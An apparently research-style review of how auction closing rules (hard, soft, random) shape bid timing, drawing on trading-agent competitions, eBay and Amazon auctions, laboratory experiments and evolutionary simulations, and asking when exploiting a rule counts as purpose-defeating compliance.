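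Its successor, ATTac-2001, was a new design. Stone, Schapire and colleagues (2011) explain in *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* that every minute the agent considered each open hotel auction in turn, assumed it would close next, and bid what the room was worth to it given the likely prices of everything else. If another auction closed first, the agent could usually revise its bid.

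They illustrate the calculation with a buyer deciding how much to bid for a camera flash. The buyer values the camera alone at $50, the flash alone at $10 and the two together at $100. It expects the camera to cost $40 with probability 25%, $70 with probability 50% and $95 with probability 25%.

- If the camera costs $40, the buyer will buy it either way. It gains $60 with the flash and $10 without, so the flash is worth $50.
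- If the camera costs $70, it is worth buying only with the flash. The buyer gains $30 with the flash and nothing without, so the flash is worth $30.
- If the camera costs $95, the buyer does better to keep the flash and skip the camera, so the flash is worth $10.

The probability-weighted average is $30, which is the right bid. ATTac-2001 calculated its bids for hotel rooms the same way, averaging over many possible sets of prices.

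It learned those prices from earlier games. Its learning method, called boosting, combined 300 simple rules, each comparing one number with a threshold. The numbers included current hotel and flight prices, the time left and when the hotels closed. The random closing order was no obstacle, because the designers knew the exact probabilities and could simulate it.

ATTac-2001 learned about prices, but its designers wrote the schedule under which it calculated for part of each minute and then bid. It therefore isn't an example of an agent discovering late bidding for itself.

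Stone and colleagues tested the value of these forecasts in controlled games between agents that differed mainly in how they predicted hotel prices. In the last 622 games, the best version with boosting scored 166 points above the average of all eight agents. A version that assumed every hotel would close at its current price scored 199 points below it, so the current price was a poor guide to the final one even under the new rule.

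### An agent that bid early and stopped looking

ATTac-2001 came second in the finals with an average of 3,622 points. Livingagents won with an average of 3,670, using a much simpler method. It planned every trip at the start of the game using average hotel prices from earlier rounds, bought all the flights and bid $1,001 for each room it needed. After that it ignored the flight and hotel auctions.

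This worked because the other agents were watching prices and avoiding expensive hotels, which kept prices down for everyone. Stone and colleagues tested an imitation called EarlyBidder against ATTac-2001:

| Agents in each game | Games | EarlyBidder's average score | ATTac-2001's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 EarlyBidder, 1 ATTac-2001 | 27 | −4,880 | 2,431 |
| 1 EarlyBidder, 7 ATTac-2001 | 197 | 2,869 | 2,494 to 2,614, depending on the version |

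A single early bidder did better than the agents around it, but seven of them bid one another into huge losses.

Livingagents made serious bids in the opening minutes, as the organisers had asked. But its rivals learned almost nothing from those bids, because the ask price was the sixteenth-highest bid and one agent needed at most eight rooms in any auction. Early bids could therefore reveal demand only if several agents made them.

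### How much the organisers achieved

With random closing, the organisers got serious bids about a third of the way into the game and a series of prices that agents could use to change their plans. However, prices in the first few minutes were not useful, and bids did not reflect the full value of a room.

Comparing the two tournaments does not isolate the effect of random closing, because the organisers also shortened the game, made flight prices drift upwards, published hotel prices less often and changed how they handed out entertainment tickets. Many of the agents were also new, and their designers could learn from the 2000 tournament.

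Even so, the closing rule is probably the main reason hotel bids came earlier. Agents bid just before the first hotel could close, as one would expect if the threat of closing made them bid. Rising flight prices gave them a reason to settle on travel dates early, but wouldn't alone have stopped them from leaving their hotel bids until the end.

It is much less clear whether the market worked better as a result. In *Trading Agents Competing*, Wellman and colleagues compared the total value of the clients' trips, after paying for flights, with the most that a central planner could have achieved. The 2001 finals reached 85.7% of that maximum and the 2002 finals 89.1%, but there is no figure for 2000 to compare them with. For the 2002 games, giving every agent an equal share of the rooms and entertainment tickets would have achieved about 95%.

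Random closing may even have caused some of the waste. Wellman and colleagues list the unknown closing order among the risks that led agents to buy spare rooms or waste flights, although they did not measure its effect separately. The organisers thought the rule was a reasonable way to promote early bidding in a competition, but acknowledged that real markets seldom use anything like it.

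## Did other trading-agent tournaments have the same problem?

Agents in other tournaments also profited in ways the organisers disliked, but rarely by obeying the letter of a rule meant to stop them. The closest parallel is a supply-chain game that began in 2003, whose organisers tried to deter two kinds of opportunistic buying and failed to deter either.

### Waiting in the Santa Fe double auction

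In 1990 and 1991 the Santa Fe Institute held a tournament for computer programs that traded in a double auction, where both buyers and sellers compete on price. Wellman and colleagues call the tournament an inspiring example for the developers of the Trading Agent Competition.

Trading alternated between two steps. First, all buyers could post bids and all sellers could post asks (offers to sell). Then only the highest bidder and the seller with the lowest ask could trade, by accepting the other's price.

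The winning program, known as Kaplan after its author, let other traders negotiate until the best bid and the best ask were close together, then took the deal. Suppose one buyer has gradually raised its bid from $60 to $69, and a seller has lowered its price from $80 to $70. A waiting buyer can now bid $70, which makes it the highest bidder, and accept the seller's price, so the buyer that did the negotiating gets nothing.

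*Characterizing Effective Trading Strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer) compared the 30 programs that took part. The simple rule of thumb significantly outperformed programs that predicted prices statistically, optimised explicitly or used sophisticated learning algorithms. *What the 2007 TAC Market Design Game Tells Us* (Niu, Cai and colleagues, 2009) attributed Kaplan's success to waiting to exploit other strategies.

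That kind of patience works only if somebody else negotiates. If every trader waited, there would be no offers to take, and trade would start only when one gave up waiting. Livingagents, the 2001 travel-game winner, had a similar weakness, since its method worked only while the other agents were watching prices. In simulations of markets like the Santa Fe one, the mix of strategies, including how many traders use Kaplan's, affects how quickly prices settle and what share of the possible gains traders capture.

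Kaplan's waiting isn't purpose-defeating compliance, though it resembles late bidding. It fails the second condition, a recorded purpose, because no rule was meant to make traders negotiate early. It would probably fail the third as well. Miller, Palmer and Rust (1992) found that prices typically converged to the level at which supply equals demand, and that the programs captured nearly 100% of the possible gains from trade. If the auction's purpose was an efficient market, it achieved that with Kaplan taking part, and the organisers had little reason to change the rules.

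### Half-price parts on the first day

The Trading Agent Competition added its supply-chain game in 2003. Six agents each ran a company that bought components, assembled personal computers and sold them to customers. Each game lasted 220 simulated days of 15 seconds each. The score was total profit, and parts or computers left over at the end counted for nothing.

Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, trace the trouble to the formula by which suppliers set their prices:

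price = base price × (1 − ½ × A/N)

Here N is the supplier's total capacity between now and the delivery date, and A is the part of that capacity it has not yet promised. A fully booked supplier charges close to the base price. On the first day suppliers have no orders, so A equals N and every component costs half its base price, the lowest price possible, whatever the delivery date.

Each customer had a maximum price between 75% and 125% of the computer's base price, which is the sum of the base prices of its parts. If those base prices added up to $1,000, an agent could buy the parts for $500 on the first day and sell the computer to a customer whose maximum was between $750 and $1,250.

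Large first-day orders were risky because nobody knew how many computers customers would want. Average demand started between 80 and 320 requests a day and could then drift up or down. If the agents all bought parts for a busy year and demand was low, they would have to cut their prices, because they had already paid for them. But each large order also used up suppliers' capacity, leaving rivals with fewer, more expensive parts later. That gave rivals more reason to place large orders on the first day too.

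In its first qualifying game, the University of Texas agent TacTex asked every supplier for 8,000 of each component. Other successful agents followed with larger and larger orders. Estelle and colleagues noticed that nobody mentioned the subject on the game's message boards, possibly because the teams knew how sensitive it was. By the last preliminary round, most agents were buying this way, including all nine that finished above Deep Maize, the University of Michigan agent that Estelle and colleagues had built.

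Deep Maize was designed to respond to demand as the year went on, so it was poorly suited to a market where agents did most of their buying on the first day. The team at first held back to avoid encouraging the trend. It then tried moderate first-day buying in the first semi-final and narrowly advanced, finishing fourth in its heat.

### An order nobody could fill

For the second semi-final, the team gave Deep Maize a way to block other agents' first-day orders. It asked each supplier for 85,000 units of each component by day 30, or 170 days' worth of production. A supplier that could not meet a request always offered as many units as it could deliver by the requested date, along with the full quantity at a later date, and reserved capacity for what it had offered. Once a supplier had dealt with Deep Maize's request, its capacity was committed until about day 172, and it had little to offer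 the next agent that day. Deep Maize then accepted the partial delivery, at most 14,000 units, and turned down the rest.

The organisers had foreseen such requests while designing the game, and tried to deter them by having suppliers give lower priority in future to any agent that refused their offers. The Michigan team decided that the penalty was worth accepting, because most rivals did their serious buying on the first day and priority on later days might not matter much. Soon after the midpoint of the first game, somebody in the tournament's chatroom asked "why we can't get hard disks?"

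The second semi-final had two heats, and Deep Maize played in only one of them. In the other, all six agents lost money, with an average loss of about $17.5 million per game. In Deep Maize's heat the average was a profit of about $7 million, leaving out one game in which a rival with a bad connection lost $364 million. The final offers another comparison, because three agents from the heat without Deep Maize then had to play against it:

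| Agent | Average profit in the semi-final, without Deep Maize | Average profit in the final, with Deep Maize |
|---|---|---|
| TacTex | −$15.54 million | $5.02 million |
| Botticelli | −$4.83 million | $3.33 million |
| WhiteBear | −$9.58 million | −$3.45 million |

All three did better when Deep Maize was blocking their first-day orders. The figures don't prove that the blocking was the cause, because each round had only nine games and the other opponents changed too. The final also included PackaTAC and RedAgent, which won the tournament ahead of Deep Maize in second place. Both PackaTAC and RedAgent bought components throughout the game instead of relying on the first day. However, a more controlled follow-up analysis by Estelle and colleagues, based on simulated games, supported their view that blocking the orders had raised profits across the field.

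Buying in bulk on the first day does not count as purpose-defeating compliance because there was no recorded purpose for it to defeat. The low price was a mistake in the formula, which people involved in the game later considered a design flaw, and agents responded to it as they would to any bargain.

Deep Maize's giant request comes much closer. The rule about refused offers had a known purpose but did not achieve it, and a request that the agent never meant to honour in full was far cheaper than actually buying 85,000 units. But the request fails the first condition, because Deep Maize did what that rule was meant to discourage and accepted the penalty. By contrast, an agent that bid $1 in the 2000 hotel auctions had done all that the inactivity rule required and suffered no penalty.

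### Why higher charges did not stop early buying

The organisers substantially revised the pricing formula for 2004 and changed other rules to discourage the early orders. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006), in *Empirical Mechanism Design*, report that these measures proved insufficient. They used simulated games to estimate how the outcome would change with the cost of storing components, a key setting that the organisers controlled. The model reproduced what had happened in the tournament and indicated that no reasonable storage cost would have been likely to work.

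A rough calculation with the 2003 prices suggests why the storage charge would have to be so high. Suppose an agent buys a year's supply of a component on the first day at half the base price, instead of paying the full base price later. If it uses the parts at a steady rate, they spend an average of half a year in storage. The charge would have to be about 100% of the base price per year to cancel the saving.

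Even a storage charge would only affect agents that took delivery at once. Under the 2003 formula, the first-day price was the same for every delivery date, so an agent could order everything early and leave the parts with the supplier, to be delivered in instalments. Jackaroo, an agent from the University of Western Sydney, did something like this in the qualifying rounds, placing large orders in the first seven days for delivery at regular intervals.

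These later orders fail the test for the same reason as Deep Maize's request. The organisers' aim was clear, but an agent that buys early and pays for storage does so because it calculates that early buying is still worth it at the new price, not because it has found a way to satisfy a rule on paper.

### Secret scoring days in the market-design game

The market-design tournament, first held in 2007, reversed the usual roles. Entrants wrote programs, called specialists, that each ran a market, and the organisers supplied the traders. A specialist decided which offers to accept, how to match them, what price to set and what fees to charge. Traders chose a market each day and tended to return to those where they had made money.

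This time the organisers worried about the deadline a year in advance. In *TAC Market Design*, a planning document for the tournament, Gerding and Parsons (2006) pointed out that traders would need several days to notice a change in fees. A specialist could therefore attract traders with low fees, then suddenly take all their profits at the end of the game, when the traders had no time to leave. The document lists three possible responses: making the end of the game uncertain, leaving the deadline alone as a feature of the competition, or keeping a known deadline but scoring the specialists at some point before it.

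They settled on a mixture of the first and the third. According to *Overview of CAT* (Cai, Gerding and colleagues, 2009), the official rules for the 2009 tournament, the organisers randomly chose the days on which scoring would start and end before each game. They announced the start day only some time after it had passed, and the end day only once it was over, usually near the end of the game. The stated purpose was to avoid the effects of a tournament having a first and a last day. Niu and colleagues, who include several of the organisers, confirm that the scored days were also secret in 2007, and say the aim was to encourage "sustainable operation".

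But the organisers kept only the scored days secret. Everybody knew that a game lasted 500 days, and most entrants based their charging policies on that. Of the nine finalists whose programs Niu and colleagues examined, eight charged less early in the game to attract traders, and five raised their charges near the end.

One of the five was the winner, IAMwildCAT, from the University of Southampton. Vytelingum, Vetsikas and colleagues (2008), in *IAMwildCAT*, explain that it took no profit for the first 80 days. It then aimed for a share of the profits that depended on how many traders it had, and raised that target over the last 100 days, most sharply over the last 40. They reasoned that a large following is worth less as the game runs out, because fewer days are left to profit from it. They say they could do this only because the length of the game was common knowledge.

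### Did the secret days work?

Niu and colleagues replayed the tournament with eight of the original programs, running ten games and scoring every day. IAMwildCAT and Jackaroo, whose team had also entered this tournament, made huge profits from charges in the last days, but these profits barely raised their final scores.

The reason is how the organisers scored profit. A specialist's daily score was the average of three numbers between 0 and 1: its share of all the profit that specialists made that day, its share of all the traders, and the proportion of the offers it accepted that led to a trade. Profit could therefore add at most a third of a point a day, however much money the specialist took. Even if a specialist's profit share had jumped from 0 to 1 for all of the last 40 days, it would have gained only about 13 points (40 × ⅓). IAMwildCAT finished the replayed games with an average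 of 240 points, 31 ahead of the second-placed program.

These replays are in one respect a harsher test than the tournament, because the final days always counted. In the tournament, some of those days might not have counted, which would have made late charges even less useful. Separating the effect of secrecy from the effect of the scoring formula would require replays in which the scored days were secret.

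The late charges broke no rule, the organisers had written down their concern before the competition, and the designers of the winning program gave their reason for raising charges. But the case probably fails the third condition. The secret days were meant to keep specialists from distorting the results by behaving differently near the end. Specialists still behaved differently, but as far as one can tell from the replays, this didn't distort the results much.

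The rule may have worked less well at the start of the game. If scoring starts on an unknown later day, a specialist can charge nothing for the first few weeks, lose little or no profit score, and keep the traders it has attracted. Hiding the first scored day may therefore have made free introductory offers more attractive, though nobody seems to have measured this.

### Tuning a market to its score

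Entrants also designed their markets around the scoring formula. The third part of the score, the success rate, was

2 × matches / (bids accepted + asks accepted).

A market can raise its success rate by arranging more trades or by accepting fewer offers. If it accepts 100 bids and 100 asks and makes 60 matches, its success rate is 120/200, or 60%. If it rejects 30 bids and 30 asks that would never have been matched, the same 60 matches give it a rate of 120/140, or about 86%.

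IAMwildCAT rejected offers that looked unlikely to trade, and in the last few rounds of each day it accepted only offers that it could match immediately. In the later rounds it also paired offers to make as many trades as possible, although this somewhat reduced the traders' total profit. In the replays, its success rate came close to 100% when it relied more on this kind of matching, but its efficiency, the share of possible gains from trade that its traders captured, fell by 5%.

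Another entrant, Mertacor, paired offers in a similar way but did not wait until the later rounds to do so. Traders with good prices made less money there and left, and Mertacor came last in the replays. Competition for traders therefore limited how far a market could raise its success rate at their expense.

Niu and colleagues found a subtler way to score well with MetroCat, their own market, which had not competed. It accepted only offers that had a good chance of being matched, judging by past trading. In one-on-one games it outscored all eight entries, beating IAMwildCAT by 0.71 to 0.59 points a day. They explain that MetroCat kept traders whose prices were uncompetitive but prevented them from placing offers. These traders counted towards its market share because they had registered, but they could not lower its success rate because it had accepted none of their offers.

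According to the official rules, the organisers used several measures because a real exchange has to attract traders to ensure liquidity, meaning enough people to trade with. A trader who cannot place an offer adds nothing to liquidity. MetroCat therefore scored well on market share partly through traders who did not serve the measure's purpose. This is specification gaming in the broad sense, but not purpose-defeating compliance, because the score measured results and did not tell specialists how or when to act. Turning away weak offers is harder to criticise. The organisers plainly knew about it and allowed it, since the 2009 rules mention it as a way to raise the success rate.

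### Changing the price, the information or the rule

In the supply-chain game, the organisers tried to deter unwanted behaviour with penalties. To set suitable penalties, they had to know how much an agent gained from the behaviour, which depended on what the other agents were doing. Losing priority on later days would have been a serious penalty if agents had bought steadily all year, but it was a mild one in 2003.

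The market-design organisers did not tell the specialists which days would count. Secrecy avoids the need to estimate the right penalty, but it works only if the organisers also hide everything else an agent could plan around. The specialists' designers planned around the length of the game instead, much as agents in the 2001 travel game had planned around the timetable of hotel closings.

The travel game's organisers had gone further and replaced the rule. Of the three approaches, only this one made the original behaviour pointless, although it did not end late bidding. The cap on profit scores in the market-design game had a similar advantage, whether or not the organisers intended it. It limited what a specialist could gain by raising fees at the last minute, so the organisers did not need to predict when a specialist would raise them or by how much.

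## How do closing rules change when people bid?

People tend to bid late when they know exactly when an auction will end. They bid earlier when a late bid extends the auction, or when the auction could end at any moment. The evidence comes from online auctions around 2000 and from laboratory experiments. Unlike the travel games, the experiments can isolate the effect of the closing rule.

### eBay and Amazon

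Around 2000, eBay and Amazon ran auctions under very similar rules, including proxy bidding, but eBay used a hard close and Amazon a soft close with ten-minute extensions. In *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, Roth and Ockenfels compared 480 auctions completed between October 1999 and January 2000, with 120 for computers and 120 for antiques from each site, and 2,279 bidders in all.

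No bid could arrive in the last ten minutes of an Amazon auction, because any bid postponed the end. They therefore timed each Amazon bid against the moment at which the auction would have ended without it. Ockenfels and Roth (2006), in *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions*, analysed the same data in more detail and gave the share of auctions whose last bid came close to the deadline:

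| Last bid came within | eBay | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| The last hour | 68% | 23% |
| The last 10 minutes | 55% | 11% |
| The last 5 minutes | 50% | 3% |
| The last minute | 37% | 0.4% |
| The last 10 seconds | 12% | 0% |

The two economists used the feedback bidders had received from past transactions as a rough measure of experience. On eBay, bidders with more feedback were more likely to bid in the last ten minutes. On Amazon they were less likely to, although that result was only weakly significant (p = 0.059).

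This is hard to explain by procrastination, or by search pages that list the auctions about to end first, since either would cause late bidding on both sites. eBay was also much bigger, with about ten times as many computers for sale, and its bidders had more feedback. These differences might explain some of the gap in late bidding, but it's hard to see why they would make experienced bidders bid later on one site and earlier on the other.

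Yahoo, a third site, let each seller choose between a hard close and a five-minute extension. Roth and Ockenfels mention preliminary work in which this choice had a less obvious effect on late bidding.

### Sniping by hand and by software

Roth and Ockenfels also sent a questionnaire to 368 people who had bid in the last minute of an eBay auction. Only a fifth replied, but 91% of those said they typically planned from early on to bid late. More than 90% never used sniping software. Many sniped by hand, with several windows open and their computer's clock set to eBay time.

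People who didn't want to sit at the screen could use software to bid for them. *The Timing of Bids in Internet Auctions* (Ockenfels and Roth, 2002) describes programs that ran on the bidder's own computer and web services such as esnipe. The user chose a maximum price and how long before the end to bid, and the software tried to submit the bid at that moment. This is a much simpler agent than those in the travel game, because a person makes all the decisions and the program only has to submit the bid on time. Most sniping programs targeted eBay, and their suppliers showed much less interest in Amazon.

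The esnipe service went up for sale in a ten-day eBay auction in late 2000. Nobody bid until the final day. In the last minute, the price rose by more than $10,000, to $35,877.77.

Sniping was risky even with software. In September 2000, 4.5% of esnipe's bids failed to get through. Of the survey respondents, 86% had at least once started a bid that arrived after the auction closed.

### Why bidding early isn't enough

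eBay advised people to enter their true maximum early and leave the rest to the proxy system. This would be good advice in a sealed-bid second-price auction. Suppose a buyer values an antique coin at $100. The buyer's own bid decides whether they win, but the next-highest bid sets the price. Bidding $90 instead of $100 saves nothing if the best rival bid is $80, and it loses a worthwhile purchase if the best rival bid is $95.

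On eBay, rivals can see that somebody has bid and can respond. Ockenfels and Roth proved that under eBay's rules no single strategy is best against every possible rival, so bidding one's value early can be a mistake.

Bidding one's full value early can be a mistake against people who raise their bids step by step, as many did. In a sample of 308 eBay auctions from October 2000, 38% of bidders bid more than once, and they tended to be less experienced. Suppose a buyer values a coin at $100 and the only rival values it at $110, but the rival opens with a bid of $20 and raises it only when somebody else takes the lead. If the buyer bids $100 early, the rival keeps going and wins at about $101. If the buyer bids $100 in the last few seconds, the rival has no time to respond, and the buyer gets the coin for $21, assuming a $1 increment.

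Late bidding can also be profitable when both bidders understand the auction, because some late bids get lost. *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005) gives an example with two bidders who value an item at $10 and $6. The minimum price is $1, a late bid has an 80% chance of arriving, and the example ignores the bid increment for simplicity.

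If both bid their values early, the $10 bidder wins and pays $6, for a gain of $4, and the $6 bidder gains nothing. If both wait until the last moment, there are four possible outcomes:

| Bids that arrive | Probability | Gain to the $10 bidder | Gain to the $6 bidder | Price paid to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | $4 | $0 | $6 |
| Only the $10 bidder's | 16% | $9 | $0 | $1 |
| Only the $6 bidder's | 16% | $0 | $5 | $1 |
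| Neither | 4% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Average | | $4.00 | $0.80 | $4.16 |

By waiting, the $6 bidder gains 80 cents on average and the $10 bidder loses nothing, while the seller gets $1.84 less than with early bids. Neither bidder can do better by bidding early, provided the other would respond at once by bidding their full value. In effect, the bidders collude against the seller without agreeing to. The incentive to wait can be much stronger. If both bidders valued the item at $10, each would gain nothing by bidding early and an average of $1.44 by waiting.

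Experts have a further reason to wait, because bidding on a genuine antique reveals that they think it is genuine, and less knowledgeable buyers may then outbid them. One survey respondent warned that a known expert who bids has "authenticated the item for free". On eBay, 59% of the antiques auctions had a last bid in the final five minutes, compared with 40% of the computer auctions, while on Amazon the figure was about 3% for both. But Ockenfels and Roth found no significant difference between antiques and computers in the eBay auctions from October 2000. They suggest that a new eBay site for dealers and auction houses may have drawn the experts away.

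A soft close removes most of the benefit of waiting, because a late bid gives rivals another ten minutes to respond. A bidder who waits still risks losing the item if the bid doesn't arrive in time.

### Testing the closing rule in the laboratory

Ariely and colleagues tested these ideas by assigning people at random to auctions with different endings. Two bidders competed for an imaginary item worth between $6 and $10 to each of them, and the winner received cash equal to their value for the item minus the price. Each auction began with an early stage, which continued until a round passed without a bid. Each person could then bid once more in a late round.

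Under the hard close, the auction ended after the late round. Under the soft close, any late bid that arrived reopened the early stage. The researchers ran the hard close in two versions, one in which a fifth of late bids got lost and one in which all of them arrived. Each of these three treatments had 48 participants, whose behaviour changed a lot over 18 auctions:

| Closing rule | Late bids that arrive | Bidders who bid late, first auction | Bidders who bid late, 18th auction | Early price as a share of the final price, after practice |
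|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft close | 80% | About 40% | About 10% | Over 90% |
| Hard close | 80% | About 40% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Hard close | 100% | About 40% | About 80% | Under 50% |

The closing rule alone was therefore enough to reproduce the pattern on eBay and Amazon, including the opposite effects of experience. The kind of collusion in the example works only if some late bids get lost, but people bid late most often when all late bids arrived. This suggests that people sniped mainly to take advantage of rivals who raised their bids step by step. People who made more early bids also earned less under the hard close, but early bidding was not significantly related to earnings under the soft close.

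Late bidding did little harm when every bid arrived. In the second half of the experiment, the person who valued the item more won 98% of those auctions, even though early prices were a poor guide to the final price. When a fifth of late bids were lost, that fell to 88%. The soft close did slightly better than the hard close on this measure and on the seller's revenue, and a sealed-bid auction with one bid each did worst on both. Ariely and colleagues urge great caution about applying these results to real auction sites, where the number of bidders and the risk of losing a bid may differ.

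Late bidding probably did more damage in the travel game than in the laboratory, because agents in the travel game had to plan whole trips around prices. People in the laboratory each wanted one item and knew its value, so they had little use for informative early prices.

### Soft closes and inactivity rules

The inactivity rule of 2000 also restarted the clock after each bid, but the 15-minute limit gave agents a final moment to wait for, which a pure soft close does not. Under a pure soft close, an agent can still prolong the auction with small bids, but its rivals get more time whenever it makes a serious one.

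Token bids also cost more when only one item is for sale. Each must beat the last, so every bid raises the price, unlike in the 16-room hotel auctions.

The drawback of a soft close is that nobody knows how long the auction will take. Suppose the price is $100, and two people who are each willing to pay $200 take turns raising the price by $1 just before each ten-minute extension runs out. They will need 100 more bids, which will take almost 17 hours. This rarely happened on Amazon. Only 28 of the 240 auctions in the sample ran past their scheduled end, and in 26 of those only one person had bid late enough to extend the auction.

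A long auction would be a bigger problem in a tournament, where each game has to finish before the next can start. The organisers could cap the extensions, but the cap would work as a hard close. Agents would again have a reason to keep the auction open until the cap and save their serious bids for the last few seconds.

### Auctions that end at random

Random closing avoids this problem because the auction can have a maximum length without a predictable end. Candle auctions used the same idea. People could bid until a candle went out, and Samuel Pepys recorded the sale of two ships this way in 1660.

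Füllbrunn and Sadrieh (2006), in *Sudden Termination Auctions*, compared three closing rules in an experiment with 216 students. Three bidders competed in each auction, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. Under the hard close, the auction always ended after six rounds. Under the "coin close", it ended after either the fifth or the sixth round, with equal probability. The candle auction could end after any round, with a probability of 5% after the first, 10% after the second and so on, up to 100% after the twentieth. Its expected length was just over five rounds.

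Experienced bidders began bidding seriously in the first round that might be the last. Under the hard close, the median bid was still well below half of the bidder's value in the fifth round and jumped to almost all of it in the sixth. Under the coin close, the jump came in the fifth round. In the candle auction, the median bid eventually reached 100% of value in the first round, when the risk of closing was only 5%.

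A small risk was enough because a low early bid saves the bidder nothing when the winner pays the second-highest bid, and it could lose them the item. Most agents in the 2001 travel game likewise waited to bid until just before the first hotel auction could close.

Yet the closing rule made no significant difference to the seller's revenue, the bidders' profits or how often the item went to the person who valued it most. The journal version, by Füllbrunn and Sadrieh (2012), describes candle auctions as "much faster" than hard closes and equally efficient. In the 2006 version, the auctions had similar average lengths by design, so the gain in speed was that people made serious bids sooner.

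Early bids made more difference when people could learn from them. *A comparison of Candle Auctions and Hard Close Auctions with Common Values* (Füllbrunn, 2009) studied auctions in which four bidders competed for an object that was worth the same to all of them, but each had only a rough private estimate of its value. Under the hard close, 80% of final bids came in the last round. Only 23% of first-round bids were high enough for the least optimistic bidder to learn anything useful from them, compared with almost 60% in the candle auction.

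The seller benefited from this. The median price exceeded the price that theory predicts for a sealed-bid auction by 388 points in the candle auction and by 135 points under the hard close. The difference is substantial, since the theory gives the winner an average profit of only 540 points. The seller's gain came out of the bidders' profits, so bidders had less reason to like the rule.

All the bidders in these experiments were present from the start. But in an online auction that lasts a week, people find the item at different times, and Füllbrunn and Sadrieh acknowledge that a random ending might come before the most interested buyers arrive. They suggest announcing such auctions early or combining the random ending with another format.

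### Is sniping purpose-defeating compliance?

Sniping on eBay meets the first condition of the test because it breaks no rule, and eBay had a page explaining that it would not accept complaints about sniping. But it fails the second condition, because there is no record that eBay introduced the hard close to make people bid early. The hard close was more likely meant to let everybody know when the auction would end, and sniping doesn't prevent that.

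eBay did tell disappointed bidders that if they had entered their maximum up front, "the outcome would not be based on time", but this was advice and not a rule.

Amazon's stated purpose for extending auctions was that "you always have an opportunity to challenge last-second bids". Anyone who sniped there gave their rivals that opportunity, so the rule achieved its purpose.

Sniping can be a problem for an auction site even if it is not purpose-defeating compliance. Ockenfels and Roth warned in 2002 that if sniping became even more common, eBay would gradually turn into a sealed-bid auction. They suggested that eBay could offer its own sniping service or change how its auctions end. eBay made a change of the second kind in August 2026, when it brought extensions to all auctions on its Australian site.

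US radio spectrum auctions come closer to the situation in the 2000 travel game. To stop bidders from saving their serious bids for the end, the designers included activity rules, which make a bidder's right to bid later depend on how much it bids now. A bidder that satisfied such a rule with token bids while holding back its serious ones could meet all four conditions.

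## Do adaptive agents and language models find late bidding by themselves?

Simulated bidders have learned to bid late by trial and error, and bidders run by a language model have bid late when told only to maximise profit. Both bid much later under a hard close than under a soft close. Nobody seems to have tested whether a learning agent discovers token bids.

In the 2000 travel game, the designers decided that their programs should wait to bid. Stone and colleagues, for example, wrote the rule that set when ATTac-2000 would start bidding seriously. If agents can find such tactics by themselves, rule-makers have to expect them even when a bidder's designers never thought of them.

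### Evolving a bidding strategy

Duffy and Ünver (2007), in *Internet Auctions with Artificial Adaptive Agents*, used a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps the most successful strategies, recombines them and makes small random changes. Their auctions resembled those on eBay and Amazon, with one item for sale and proxy bidding, but were divided into eight periods, and each bidder could bid once per period. A bid in the last period had a 10% chance of getting lost. The hard-close auction ended after the eighth period. In the soft-close auction, a bid that arrived in the eighth period added a ninth, and the auction continued until a period passed without a new bid.

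In each period of this experiment, a bidder can bid its full value for the item, two thirds of it, one third of it, or nothing. Its strategy for an auction consists of three whole numbers, which give the periods in which to bid the full value, two thirds and one third, with 0 meaning never. For example, (8, 6, 1) means bidding a third in the first period, two thirds in the sixth and the full value in the eighth. Under the soft close, a fourth number determines whether to bid the full value in any extra periods.

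Each strategy contains two such plans and a rule for switching between them. The rule depends only on whether, in the previous auction, a rival's bid arrived in the last period or later. A bidder can therefore reward or punish its rivals for their timing, but only in the next auction.

The simulation started with 30 random strategies. It drew 300 small groups of them in turn, had each group play 20 auctions in a row, and then compared the strategies' average profits. It copied the best six into the next generation. It made the other 24 by cutting two parent strategies at the same random point and swapping the pieces, and more profitable strategies were more likely to become parents. Every number in the new strategies then had a 1% chance of changing at random. Duffy and Ünver ran this for 4,000 generations and repeated the whole process 20 times for each closing rule and number of bidders.

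The table gives the share of bidders whose bids arrived in the last scheduled period, averaged over the final 100 generations:

| Bidders per auction | Hard close | Soft close | Chance that all of a bidder's rivals lose their late bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 9% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | 7% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

### Why two bidders waited and five did not

Waiting was profitable because some late bids got lost, as in the example from Ariely and colleagues. Suppose two bidders both value an item at about $100 and have each bid $67 early on. If both then bid $100 in the last period, each gains an average of about $3.17 per auction, mostly because sometimes only one of the late bids gets through, and that bidder wins at about $67.

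Each bidder could do slightly better by bidding early while the other waits. An early bid of $100 is certain to arrive, and it raises that bidder's average gain to $3.33. Duffy and Ünver proved that, in a single auction with two bidders and no minimum increment, bidding the full value before the last period is always at least as good as waiting. They compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people do best by cooperating but each is tempted to defect.

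Repeated play made cooperation possible. With two bidders and a hard close, the most common type of strategy starts with late bidding and continues as long as the rival also bids late. It switches to early bidding if the rival bids early, and returns to late bidding after an auction in which neither bids late. About 42% of strategies followed this pattern, and another 36% followed it but started with an early bid. Fewer than 1% bid late whatever the rival did. When groups met for only one auction instead of 20, late bidding fell to about 1%, because there was no later auction in which to punish early bidding.

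The effect disappears with more bidders because a bidder gets the item cheaply only if all its rivals lose their late bids. With n bidders, the chance of that is 0.1<sup>n−1</sup>, or one in ten with two bidders and one in 10,000 with five. With five bidders, waiting therefore has almost no benefit, but the bidder still runs a 10% risk of losing its own bid.

A soft close has a similar effect even with two bidders. If one late bid arrives and the other gets lost, the auction continues and the bidder whose bid was lost can try again. With two bidders, about 90% of the strategies that evolved under the soft close bid early every time.

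### Who gained from the waiting

With two bidders, the seller received 95% of the item's average value under the hard close and 97% under the soft close. The difference shrank to about 0.2 percentage points with three bidders and disappeared with four or five. Duffy and Ünver conclude that hard closes favour buyers and soft closes favour sellers.

The revenue results are less robust than the timing results. When every last-period bid arrived, the two-bidder hard close brought in 98% of the average value and the soft close 83%. The soft close brought in 80% when bidders in the extra periods had to raise their bids in steps instead of bidding their full value at once. A seller could not safely choose between the two closing rules on this evidence.

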